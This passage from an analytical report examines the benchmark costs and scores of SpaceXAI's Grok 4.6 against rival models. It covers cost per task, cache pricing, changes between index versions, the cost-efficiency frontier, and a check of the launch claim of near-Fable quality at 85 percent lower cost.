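| Grok 4.6, xhigh, version 5.0.2, whole index | 79.9 million | $479 | at least $2,754 | at most 17% |

Output makes up a larger share of the bill for running the whole index than of the cost per task. The full run includes thousands of short questions, and most of their cost is output. The cost per task uses the index weights, which give those questions less influence and the agent jobs more.

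In every row, input is at least 73 percent of the cost. The firm's remark better fits GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, whose output, priced at $20 per million tokens, made up 52 percent of the version 4.3 bill. Grok's output is cheap enough that input makes up most of its cost.

Raising the effort setting adds mostly input cost too.

| Effort | Score, version 4.1.1 | Score, version 4.3 | Cost per task, version 4.3 | Output tokens per task, version 4.3 |
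|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52 | 35 | $0.48 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 59 | 43 | $1.50 | 28,000 |
| High | 61 | 44 | $1.86 | 36,000 |
| Xhigh | 60 | 44 | $2.32 | 38,000 |

Going from low to high effort adds $1.38 per task, but the 26,000 extra output tokens account for only 16 cents of that. The rest of the increase comes from input, so at higher effort the agent must be taking more turns, carrying a longer record, or both. Going from high to xhigh adds another 46 cents, of which only about a cent is for output, and doesn't improve the score.

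### Why Grok 4.5 cost $0.31

Five weeks before Grok 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put Grok 4.5 at $0.31 per task. Grok 4.6 cost 2.7 times as much per task, although its list prices were the same.

Grok 4.6's cached input costs more than Grok 4.5's does now, but the July announcement lists Grok 4.5's at the same $0.50, which fits Kharisma's account of a later cut. If Artificial Analysis used the rate it published, it calculated both the $0.31 and the $0.84 with cached input at $0.50, so the price of cached input explains none of the difference between them.

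Some of the difference comes from remeasuring Grok 4.5. MindStudio's August figure of about 36 cents is five cents higher than the July figure. This increase is the net effect of the 30 July revision, the new index version, the lower cached rate and any change in the measured hit rate. It would presumably have been larger without the cut to the cached rate.

That leaves a gap of 48 cents between the two models in August. If Grok 4.5 still used 14,000 output tokens per task, as it did in July, input accounted for about 28 of its 36 cents. Even if all of that input came from the cache, raising the cached-input rate from $0.30 to $0.50 would have added only 18 cents. At least 30 cents of the gap therefore came from Grok 4.6 using more tokens.

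Version 4.3 allows a cleaner comparison because both models ran the same tasks at high effort. Grok 4.5 cost $1.04 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, and Grok 4.6 cost $1.86. Grok 4.6 scored 44 and Grok 4.5 scored 39. The breakdown of the 82-cent increase depends on the cache hit rate, which is assumed to be the same for both models in the table.

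| Assumed cache hit rate | Dearer cached input | More output tokens | More input tokens | Implied growth in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22 cents | 5 cents | 55 cents | 50% |
| 90% | 34 cents | 5 cents | 43 cents | 35% |
| 100% | 59 cents | 5 cents | 18 cents | 12% |

Output per task grew by a third, from 27,000 tokens to 36,000. If input grew by about as much, the cache hit rate was close to 90 percent, and the higher cache price accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase in cost per task, with heavier token use accounting for the rest. This is an estimate, since input may not have grown at the same rate as output, but on any row of the table the same work cost substantially more, even though SpaceXAI's headline price didn't change.

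### Why the same model now shows $4.68 and a score of 31

Artificial Analysis now lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 at $4.68 per task, 5.6 times the August figure of $0.84, and its score has fallen from 61 to 31. The index and the effort setting have both changed since then, while token prices have stayed the same.

| Index version | Effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August) | high | 61 | $0.84 |
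| 4.3 (September) | high | 44 | $1.86 |
| 4.3 (September) | xhigh | 44 | $2.32 |
| 5.0.2 (December) | xhigh | 31 | $4.68 |

The cost per task rose by a factor of 2.2 from version 4.1.1 to 4.3 at high effort, and doubled from 4.3 to 5.0.2 at xhigh. Raising the effort from high to xhigh on version 4.3 added only 25 percent, so most of the increase comes from the change in tasks.

In September, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond and the banking test and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0. It added AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows across several business apps, and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. It also added AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long office projects, which has 15 percent of the weight and a limit of 500 turns.

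Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 used about 0.5 billion input tokens "on average" on the AA-Briefcase evaluation. This figure must cover all 91 tasks in the benchmark, because even a task with 53 turns and a full 500,000-token context window on each turn would use only 26.5 million. That works out at about 5.5 million input tokens per task, which would cost about $2.75 even if every token came from the cache. At a weight of 15 percent, AA-Briefcase alone would then add at least 41 cents to the index's cost per task, nearly half of the August figure.

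Version 5.0, in October, continued this shift. The firm removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam. It gave 15 percent of the weight each to FrontierCode 2.0, in which models make changes to real open-source software, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in which they do scientific research at a command line. These two and the ordinary Terminal-Bench account for 40 percent of the weight but only 268 of the roughly 5,150 tasks. About 4,000 of the other tasks are single questions.

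The index includes so many short questions that the simple average cost is far below $4.68. At a 90 percent cache hit rate, running the whole index once on Grok 4.6 would cost about $3,440, or 67 cents per task. The weighted figure is seven times as high because a few hundred long agent jobs count for far more than their share of the tasks.

Output did not cause the increase in cost per task. At xhigh effort, Grok 4.6 generated 97 million output tokens on version 4.3 and 79.9 million on version 5.0.2, so its output bill fell from about $582 to $479 while its cost per task doubled. Input makes up at least $2,275 of the current bill, so output is at most 17 percent of the total, and would be 14 percent at a 90 percent hit rate.

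The lower score also comes from harder tests. Readers can recalculate the score of 31 from the version 5 weights and the results Artificial Analysis publishes for Grok 4.6. AA-Briefcase produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons instead of a percentage, so the firm converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Grok 4.6's rating of 1538 becomes 52 percent.

| Evaluation | Weight | Grok 4.6 at xhigh | Points |
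|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 52% | 7.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 46% | 4.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard problems | 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 67% | 3.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 60% | 3.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 20% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 3% | 0.4 |
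| Total | 100% | | 31.0 |

The same model scores 88 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which counted toward the August index, and 17 percent on version 4.1. It scores 44 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 22 percent on HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question set that replaced it.

A good part of the current $4.68 figure is the cost of long Terminal-Bench-Science attempts that produced nothing usable. The benchmark has 15 percent of the weight in both the cost and the score, and Grok 4.6 fails 97 percent of its attempts there.

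### Which figures can be compared

Costs per task are comparable only if they come from the same index version and each has a stated effort setting. On the same version at the same effort, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much to run as Grok 4.5. Comparing Grok 4.5's $0.31 from July with Grok 4.6's current $4.68 would put the ratio at 15. A change in score between versions may also come from the tests as well as the model, so Raschka (2026), a gallery of language-model designs, stores results from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and ranks models on one version at a time.

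Artificial Analysis updates prices and cache hit rates between versions, so a comparison is safest when both figures come from the same chart on the same day.

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* gives no score or cost for that model on version 5, the current index, so version 4.3 remains the better basis for comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6. For Grok 4.6, the firm gives a version 5 cost only at xhigh effort, although SpaceXAI's default is high. On version 4.3, high effort cost 20 percent less than xhigh. If the same ratio held on version 5, a task at the default setting would cost about $3.75.

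## Whether Grok 4.6 led on cost efficiency

Grok 4.6 led on cost efficiency only in the sense that, in August 2026, it was the cheapest model within two points of the top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Other models, including the older Grok 4.5, scored far more index points per dollar, and several models were on the Pareto frontier with it. By December, Grok 4.6 was no longer on the frontier, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 26 points higher at about a fifth of the cost per task.

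At launch, Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 on the cost-efficiency frontier, both for the index as a whole and for every agentic evaluation in it, but did not say it led outright.

### The frontier in August

The table shows which of eight combinations of model and effort setting were on the frontier. When two cost the same, only the higher-scoring one counts as on the frontier.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Beaten by |
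|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.03 (July) | none |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 62 | $2.75 (July) | Opus 5, on both |
| Grok 4.6, high | 61 | $0.84 | none |
| Kimi K3 | just under 61 | $0.84 | Grok 4.6, on score |
| Grok 4.5, high | 56 | $0.36 | none |
| GLM-5.2, max | 53 | $0.44 | Grok 4.5, on both |
| Grok 4.6, low | 52 | $0.25 | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | 50 (July) | $0.028 (July) | none |

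Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 both cost $0.84 per task, but Grok scored about a point higher, which kept Kimi K3 off the frontier. If Kimi K3 had scored slightly higher than Grok, it would have taken Grok's place. A new measurement of either model's cache hit rate could also have broken the tie on cost.

The costs don't all come from the same week. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave the costs of Opus 5 and Fable 5 on 24 July, and Willison described the chart with V4 Flash a week later. The cost of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2*, which uses the August index. Between July and the Grok launch, the firm's cost for Grok 4.5 rose by 16 percent and its cost for Kimi K3 fell by 11 percent, so the July costs could be off by about that much. Even so, Opus 5 would still have cost more than twice as much as Grok 4.6.

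The July scores also need adjusting, because Opus 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each gained two points when the index changed in August. If V4 Flash also gained two points, it would score about 52, the same as Grok 4.6 at low effort, at a ninth of the cost. DeepSeek's price rise on 16 August would have raised V4 Flash's off-peak cost to between 4.4 and 7 cents per task, depending on its mix of tokens, which is still less than a third of the 25 cents for Grok 4.6 at low effort.

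GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Grok 4.6 at 61, and Willison's chart put Sol's cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. Since Grok was on the frontier, Sol at max effort can't have been cheaper than Grok, unless Sol's unrounded score was slightly lower. OpenAI's price cut nine days after the launch may have changed this. For the mix of tokens that Sol used in September, the new rates lower its cost by about 28 percent. If Sol cost less than about $1.16 per task before the cut, it would have pushed Grok off the frontier afterward.

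Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max is harder to compare with Grok 4.6 on cost efficiency. It can't have scored above 61 overall, because Artificial Analysis ranked Grok behind only Anthropic's models. Qwen beat Grok on the banking test, by 51.3 percent to 50.7, but it must have cost more to run, because Grok is on that test's cost-performance frontier.

The 13 August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53, eight points below Grok 4.6, but was probably much cheaper per task. An earlier release cost $0.03 per task on a different Artificial Analysis composite, the Strategy & Ops Index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. DeepSeek's August price increase would raise that to between $0.05 and $0.18 off-peak.

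### The cheapest model near the top

Artificial Analysis suggested that buyers compare Grok 4.6 with the models within two points of it, and named Opus 5 and Sol. Fable 5 was also in that range. Grok 4.6 had the lowest cost per task of the four, about 40 percent of Opus 5's, so it led by this definition.

The result depends on the score a buyer requires. A two-point limit narrowly excludes Kimi K3, which cost the same as Grok 4.6. A buyer who accepted a score of 56 could have used Grok 4.5 and paid 57 percent less, while one who required at least 62 would have needed Opus 5.

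The ranking of the top models also depends on the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Fable 5 scored 161 and Opus 5 scored 159 on the research institute Epoch AI's composite index, with Sol ahead of both. Artificial Analysis's index has the reverse order. Because the indexes disagree, a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of which model is better.

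In September, the gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 grew from two points to seven because version 4.3 of the index used harder tests. Opus 5 at max effort scored 51 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, while Grok 4.6 scored 44. Grok therefore led on cost efficiency among models "near the top" only for about as long as the August index was in use.

OpenAI could make a similar claim for its own model by choosing a different benchmark. Two weeks before the Grok launch, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that Sol beat Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index at less than half the cost.

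### Points per dollar

Dividing each score by its cost per task gives a very different ranking.

| Model and effort | Index points per dollar |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | about 1,800 |
| Grok 4.6, low | 208 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 156 |
| GLM-5.2, max | 120 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 23 |

Grok 4.6 at its default setting ranks fifth of seven in points per dollar. V4 Flash gets about 25 times as many. Grok 4.6 gets more points per dollar at low effort than at its default setting, but it is also less capable.

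The measure favors weak, cheap models because costs vary much more than scores. The best score in the table is about a quarter higher than the worst, while the highest cost is nearly 100 times the lowest. Dividing one by the other therefore gives nearly the same ranking as cost alone.

The scale's zero point is another problem for measuring points per dollar. The August index gave 4 percent of its weight to not giving false answers. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would earn all 4 of those points for almost nothing and beat every real model on points per dollar.

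Two attempts by a model that scores 30 also aren't equivalent to one by a model that scores 60, since both attempts may fail at the same hard step. On the Strategy & Ops Index, The Decoder found that Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much per task as V4 Pro for a lead of 12 points. Whether that lead justifies the extra cost depends on what would fail without it.

The cost of each additional point is more useful to a buyer choosing among models on the frontier. This table uses V4 Flash's adjusted score of 52.

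| Moving up from | To | Extra points | Extra cost per task | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | 4 | $0.33 | 8 cents |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | 5 | $0.48 | 10 cents |
| Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 2 | $1.19 | 60 cents |

The best argument for Grok 4.6 is that each additional point of capability cost about 10 cents up to its score and six times as much beyond it. A company running a million routine tasks would have had good reason to choose Grok over a more expensive model. But the extra $1.19 for Opus 5 is easy to justify if a slightly better draft saves a lawyer ten minutes.

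### Rivals at lower effort

Artificial Analysis compared Grok 4.6 at its default setting with Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol at max, the setting at which each thinks longest. Opus 5 may match Grok's quality at a lower setting, so the $2.03 probably overstates the cost of matching Grok.

On GDPval-AA, the test of work tasks that had a fifth of the weight in August, Opus 5 uses about eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low. Its rating ranges from about 1454 to 1861 across its settings. Grok 4.6's rating of 1753 is roughly three quarters of the way up that range, so Opus 5 could have matched it at a setting below max.

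Across the whole index, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at high and xhigh effort could outperform both Claude Sonnet 5 and its own predecessor, Opus 4.8, while costing less per task than either. At max effort, Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 per task and Sonnet 5 cost $1.53. Sonnet 5 has the same $2 input price as Grok 4.6 and a much lower cached rate, yet at max effort it cost nearly twice as much per task. The Decoder also concluded that Opus 5's lower settings were better value.

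Grok's advantage over Opus 5 at equal quality was therefore probably smaller than its advantage over Opus 5 at its max setting, although none of this shows that Opus 5 could reach 61 points for $0.84. The shape of the frontier also depends on which settings the chart includes. By November, Artificial Analysis was publishing a separate chart with every effort setting of selected releases, which is better suited to this comparison.

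At lower scores, Grok 4.6 had stronger competition. In July, Opus 5's lower settings were just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family on the frontier, even before OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the family's smallest model. Luna at max effort scored 52 in August, the same as Grok 4.6 at low. At the new prices, Luna's input tokens cost a tenth as much as Grok's and its output tokens a fifth, so Luna would have needed at least five times as many tokens to cost the same 25 cents.

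By September, an Opus model could cost less per task than Grok 4.6, even though Grok's list prices for new input and output were at least 60 percent below Opus 5's. On version 4.3, Opus 5 cost $1.10 per task at low effort, while Grok 4.6 cost $1.50 at medium and $1.86 at high. However, Opus 5 scores lower at low effort than at max, so the lower cost doesn't by itself make it the better buy.

### Fewer turns on long office projects

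Grok 4.6's most striking efficiency result was on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos for realistic business projects. Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 used about 53 turns and 0.5 billion input tokens "on average", while Opus 5 at max effort used about 103 turns and 2.0 billion.

Opus 5's token count, like Grok's, must be a total for the benchmark's 91 tasks. If it covered a single task of 103 turns, the model would have averaged about 19 million tokens a turn, which is more than its context window of 1 million tokens can hold.

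Dividing the totals by 91 gives more sensible figures.

| | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5, max |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 53 | 103 |
| Input tokens per task | 5.5 million | 22 million |
| Average input per turn | 104,000 | 213,000 |
| Input cost per task, if all cached | $2.75 | $11.00 |

Grok 4.6 used a quarter as much input as the other model because it took half as many turns and its record was half as long on the average turn. This part of its bill was about 75 percent lower, entirely because it used fewer tokens. A comparison of list prices would not show this saving, since cached tokens cost $0.50 per million for both models.

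The short runs also helped Grok 4.6 avoid SpaceXAI's surcharge for long records. Its record averaged 104,000 tokens, so if it grew evenly from a small start, it reached about 208,000 by the last turn, just past the point where SpaceXAI doubles its rates. At Opus 5's average length, SpaceXAI would have charged the doubled rates for about half of the run.

Opus 5 took more turns but had a higher AA-Briefcase rating, 1720 to Grok 4.6's 1577. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 143-point gap means that the stronger model wins about 70 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis described Grok 4.6 as a model that "reaches a comparable answer in half the turns". That is generous to Grok in a comparison with Opus 5, but it fits better in one with Fable 5, which was rated 1574.

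### The frontier in December 2026

Since August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot have all released stronger models. Artificial Analysis has also moved to version 5 of its index, whose longer agent tasks raised the cost per task. All the figures in this table are from version 5, though the firm collected them between late October and December and made small revisions during that period.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
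|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 62 | $2.50 to $5.00 (estimate) |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 60 | under $3.88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | about $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | $4.68 |

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 and published the costs for Opus 5.5, which then scored 58 at max effort. The figures for the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and the score and cost of Fable 5.2 come from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

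Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol at about 15 percent of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's $6.24, or about $0.94. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of output and uncached input by 20 percent and of cached input by 60 percent. If the new Astra uses as many tokens as the old one, its cost falls by between 20 and 60 percent.

Grok 4.6 is now far from the frontier. Every other row in the table scores higher, and at least three of the eight also cost less. GPT-6.2 Astra is a fourth unless its cost is near the top of the estimated range. Opus 5.5 at low effort scores four points higher at about a fifth of the cost.

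Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that Grok narrowly beat in August, scored 46 when version 5 came out. Two cheaper-tier Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Artificial Analysis reported in mid-November that OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier and Anthropic's and Meta's made up the rest, so no SpaceXAI model was on it.

A different effort setting wouldn't help much. On version 4.3, Grok 4.6 cost about a fifth as much at low effort as at xhigh. If the same ratio held on version 5, low effort would cost about $0.97 per task, but the score would presumably drop well below 31. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 for about the same cost.

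Newer models account for only part of the fall. GPT-6 Astra, released three weeks after Grok 4.6, matched its score of 61 on the August index, but on version 5 Astra scores 57 and Grok 4.6 scores 31. This 26-point gap on the newer tests means Grok 4.6's place beside the leaders in August was less secure than its score suggested, at least for long coding and scientific work.

Rivals have also cut the price that matters most for agents. The last column of this table shows the cost, excluding cache-write fees, of the agent turn used earlier to compare list prices, which has 100,000 cached input tokens, 5,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

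| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Agent turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $0.100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $0.120 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.060 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $0.045 |
| Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $0.066 |

Of the models compared here, Grok 4.6 has the lowest prices for new input and output but the highest for cached input. Fable 5.2's new input costs four times as much as Grok's, but its cached input costs less than half as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The agent turn cost 20 cents on Fable 5 in August and costs 10 cents on Fable 5.2. Both Gemini models are now cheaper than Grok for that turn, although Carbon is only slightly cheaper. Its margin was larger before Google's introductory half-price offer ended on 30 November.

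Fable 5.2 is cheap per turn but has the highest cost per task in the comparison, at $26.54. It used 28.3 billion input tokens on the index, about six times as many as Grok 4.6, and took 44 minutes per task, against about 13 for Grok. GPT-6.2 Sol's average task costs about a fifth as much as Grok's, even though OpenAI charges $10 for its output, two thirds more than SpaceXAI charges for Grok's. Both companies charge $2 for new input.

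Sol isn't the best value for every kind of work. It scored three points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, mostly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code. On the same index, Gemini 4 Neon in Google's coding agent scored 59 at $6.86 per task, and Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61. These figures are more relevant than the general index for a buyer who mainly needs a coding agent.

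## Checking the claim of near-Fable quality at 85 percent lower cost

The 85 percent saving is correct at list prices if a customer sends three new input tokens for every output token. It is also close to the 84 percent saving on Cursor's own coding benchmark in August, but the saving on Artificial Analysis's broader index was about 69 percent. "Near-Fable quality" was a fair description of Grok 4.6 for office work and everyday coding, but the model was clearly behind Claude Fable 5 on harder software tasks.

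### What Gavin Baker said and what his fund owns

Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the technology hedge fund Atreides Management, thought Grok 4.6 performed about as well as Fable 5 Max, according to a story on the launch by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). He reportedly put its input tokens at 80 percent cheaper and its output tokens at 88 percent cheaper. The story paraphrases him and doesn't name the test behind his judgment of quality. The 85 percent figure lies between the two he reportedly gave, but its basis is unconfirmed, as is whether Baker used it himself.

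The 80 and 88 percent savings exactly match the differences in list prices, so Baker was probably comparing prices per token. Wallstreetcn cautioned that the saving on real tasks could differ.

Baker's fund, Atreides Management, stood to gain from good news about Grok. On 30 June it held 27.3 million shares of SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company. Equibles' *Atreides Management, LP*, a page compiled from regulatory filings, values the stake at $4.67 billion and lists it as the fund's largest position. Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026) puts it at roughly 42 percent of the disclosed portfolio, while Equibles gives 33 percent because its total includes options. SpaceX was still the fund's top holding in its third-quarter filing, according to HoldingsIntel's *Atreides Management, LP*.

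Xu reports in *对冲基金经理Gavin Baker* that Baker also praised the company publicly, saying in June that it could well become the most important business in human history. None of this makes his claim about Grok wrong, and anyone can check the prices.

### Where 85 percent could come from

Without caching, every mix of input and output gives a saving between 80 and 88 percent. If a customer sends *r* tokens of new input for each token of output, the saving is

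1 − (2*r* + 6) ÷ (10*r* + 50)

which equals 85 percent only when *r* is 3. Other ways of measuring the cost give different savings.

| Basis | Grok 4.6 | Fable 5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $2.00 | $10.00 | 80% |
| Output, per million tokens | $6.00 | $50.00 | 88% |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.50 | $1.00 | 50% |
| Three new input tokens to one output token | $3.00 | $20.00 | 85% |
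| Seven cached, two new and one output token | $1.35 | $7.70 | 82% |
| Agent turn with 100,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new and 1,000 output | $0.066 | $0.200 | 67% |
| Artificial Analysis index, per task | $0.84 (August) | $2.75 (July) | 69% |
| CursorBench 3.2, per task | $2.81 | $17.32 | 84% |

Artificial Analysis uses the mix of seven, two and one to summarize a model's prices, but this mix still has far more output than most agent work. Grok 4.6 had an input-to-output ratio of 57 to one on the current index. At that ratio, with 90 percent of the input cached on both models, the saving would be 73 percent.

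The saving measured on the index was 69 percent, below the claimed 85 percent, although the two costs come from different months and the figure could be off by a few points either way. A customer who budgeted for an 85 percent saving would expect to pay 15 cents for each dollar spent on Fable 5. With a 69 percent saving, the customer would pay 31 cents, about twice as much.

CursorBench matches the claim most closely, but it can't have been the basis for a claim made at launch, because its costs for Grok 4.6 became widely known nine days later, on 21 August. The three-to-one blend is a likelier source, or someone may have picked a round number between 80 and 88.

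### CursorBench 3.2

CursorBench is Cursor's internal test of coding agents, with tasks taken from real sessions in its editor. According to Epoch AI, the tasks include finding bugs, editing and reorganizing code, planning changes and reviewing other people's work. Most involve several files, and the instructions are deliberately ambiguous. Schmidt, whose team at Cursor runs the test, said in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that this is because real users seldom define their problem well, so a model has to work out what they want before it can fix anything.

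Cursor runs most models at several effort settings. It calculates the average cost per task from each model's list prices and token use, including cached input and cache writes.

SpaceXAI's launch post gave Grok 4.6 a score of 69.9 percent at high effort, against 70.5 percent for Fable 5 at max effort. On 21 August, Musk shared another user's table that listed Grok 4.6 at 70.8 percent and $2.81 per task at xhigh effort, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). The rivals' figures in that table match Cursor's own.

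| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Saving with Grok 4.6 at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 70.8% | $2.81 | |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70.5% | $17.32 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 | 66% |
| Grok 4.6, high | 69.9% | not in the launch post | |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 69.3% | $7.35 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5, xhigh | 68.4% | $11.73 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 | 51% |
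| Claude Opus 5, high | 66.7% | $3.91 | 28% |
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | $1.51 | none: Grok 4.6 costs 86% more |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 64.9% | $2.89 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 61.1% | $1.97 | none: Grok 4.6 costs 43% more |
| Kimi K3, max | 60.8% | $2.70 | none: Grok 4.6 costs 4% more |

The Terra and Luna costs predate OpenAI's July price cuts, which would lower them to about $2.31 and $0.39.

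Grok's 0.3-point lead over Fable 5 is too small to mean much, since Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be statistically meaningful. Costs vary too, since Grok 4.5 cost slightly more at medium effort than at high. Still, "matched" is a fair description, and the 84 percent saving is far too large to be noise. Comparing Grok with Fable 5's most expensive setting is also reasonable, because Fable 5 scored at least two points lower at every other setting.

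### Cursor's stake in the result

Cursor, which belongs to SpaceX, helped train the model it was testing. In its launch post, Cursor announces Grok 4.6 "together with SpaceXAI" and describes the training as joint work. Cursor also chose the tasks, wrote the grading criteria and built the software in which the agents ran. Even if Cursor did not intend to favor Grok, a model it helped develop may suit its tools and users better than a rival does.

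Cursor also disclosed that SpaceXAI had unintentionally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark. Cursor said it had removed the data for future models, which should include Grok 4.6. But SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to write training examples for Grok 4.6, so the newer model may still have a small indirect advantage.

An independent coding test is less favorable to Grok. In *Agents on Rails*, the project behind the web framework Ruby on Rails gives models 21 small tasks in an existing application, such as a bug report or a feature request. Each model tries every task three times at its default effort, and hidden tests check the result. By 17 August, Ruby on Rails (2026) had these results:

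| Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83% |

Fable 5 solved 57 of its 63 runs and Grok 4.6 solved 52. The five-run gap could come from as few as two tasks, so it is weak evidence that Fable 5 is better at such work, but it is a reason to doubt that the tie on CursorBench would hold outside Cursor. Kimi K3's results differ even more between the two tests. It trailed Grok 4.6 by ten points on CursorBench and beat it by seven on the Rails tasks.

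### Longer coding tasks

Later versions of Cursor's benchmark are also less favorable to Grok, which suggests that Cursor isn't choosing tasks to keep its own model on top. Version 4.0 added longer problems, including investigations and managing running jobs. Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort scored 41.4 percent and cost $6.10 per task. Opus 5 at max effort, which Grok had narrowly beaten on version 3.2, scored 46.6 percent and cost $11.95.

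Fable 5 isn't in the version 4.0 table, but its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 51.8 percent at $17.28. Grok was 65 percent cheaper than Fable 5.1 and scored ten points lower. The saving over Fable 5 would probably have been larger, because Anthropic charges four times as much for cached input on Fable 5 as on Fable 5.1. Opus 5 at low effort scored slightly higher than Grok 4.6 at its default setting and cost less, with 40.7 percent at $4.87 compared with 40.4 percent at $5.20.

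On version 4.1, Cursor lists Grok 4.6 at 44.3 percent and $5.26 per task, and Fable 5.2 at max effort at 61.3 percent and $48.11. Grok costs 89 percent less, which exceeds the claimed 85 percent, but it scores 17 points lower. Fable 5.2 at low effort scores 53.4 percent at $4.26, so it now scores much higher than Grok 4.6 and is cheaper. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, slightly outscores Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort for $0.56.

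Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI's newer model, also shows that list prices are a poor guide to the cost of long tasks. It has the same rates as Grok 4.6, but at xhigh effort it costs $10.19 per task on version 4.1, nearly twice as much, and scores 48.6 percent. *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026), published on the model's release day, warned that heavy token use could cancel out the low rates.

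### Quality on SpaceXAI's own table

At launch, SpaceXAI compared the models on ten benchmarks. It ran Grok at high effort and used the best published results it could find for the rivals at max effort. The first three rows are index scores or ratings, and the rest are percentages.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 62 | 61 | 56 |
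| GDPval-AA v2 | 1753 | 1741 | 1728 | 1526 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 | 1574 | 1502 | 1313 |
| Harvey LAB | 15.8 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 47.1 |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
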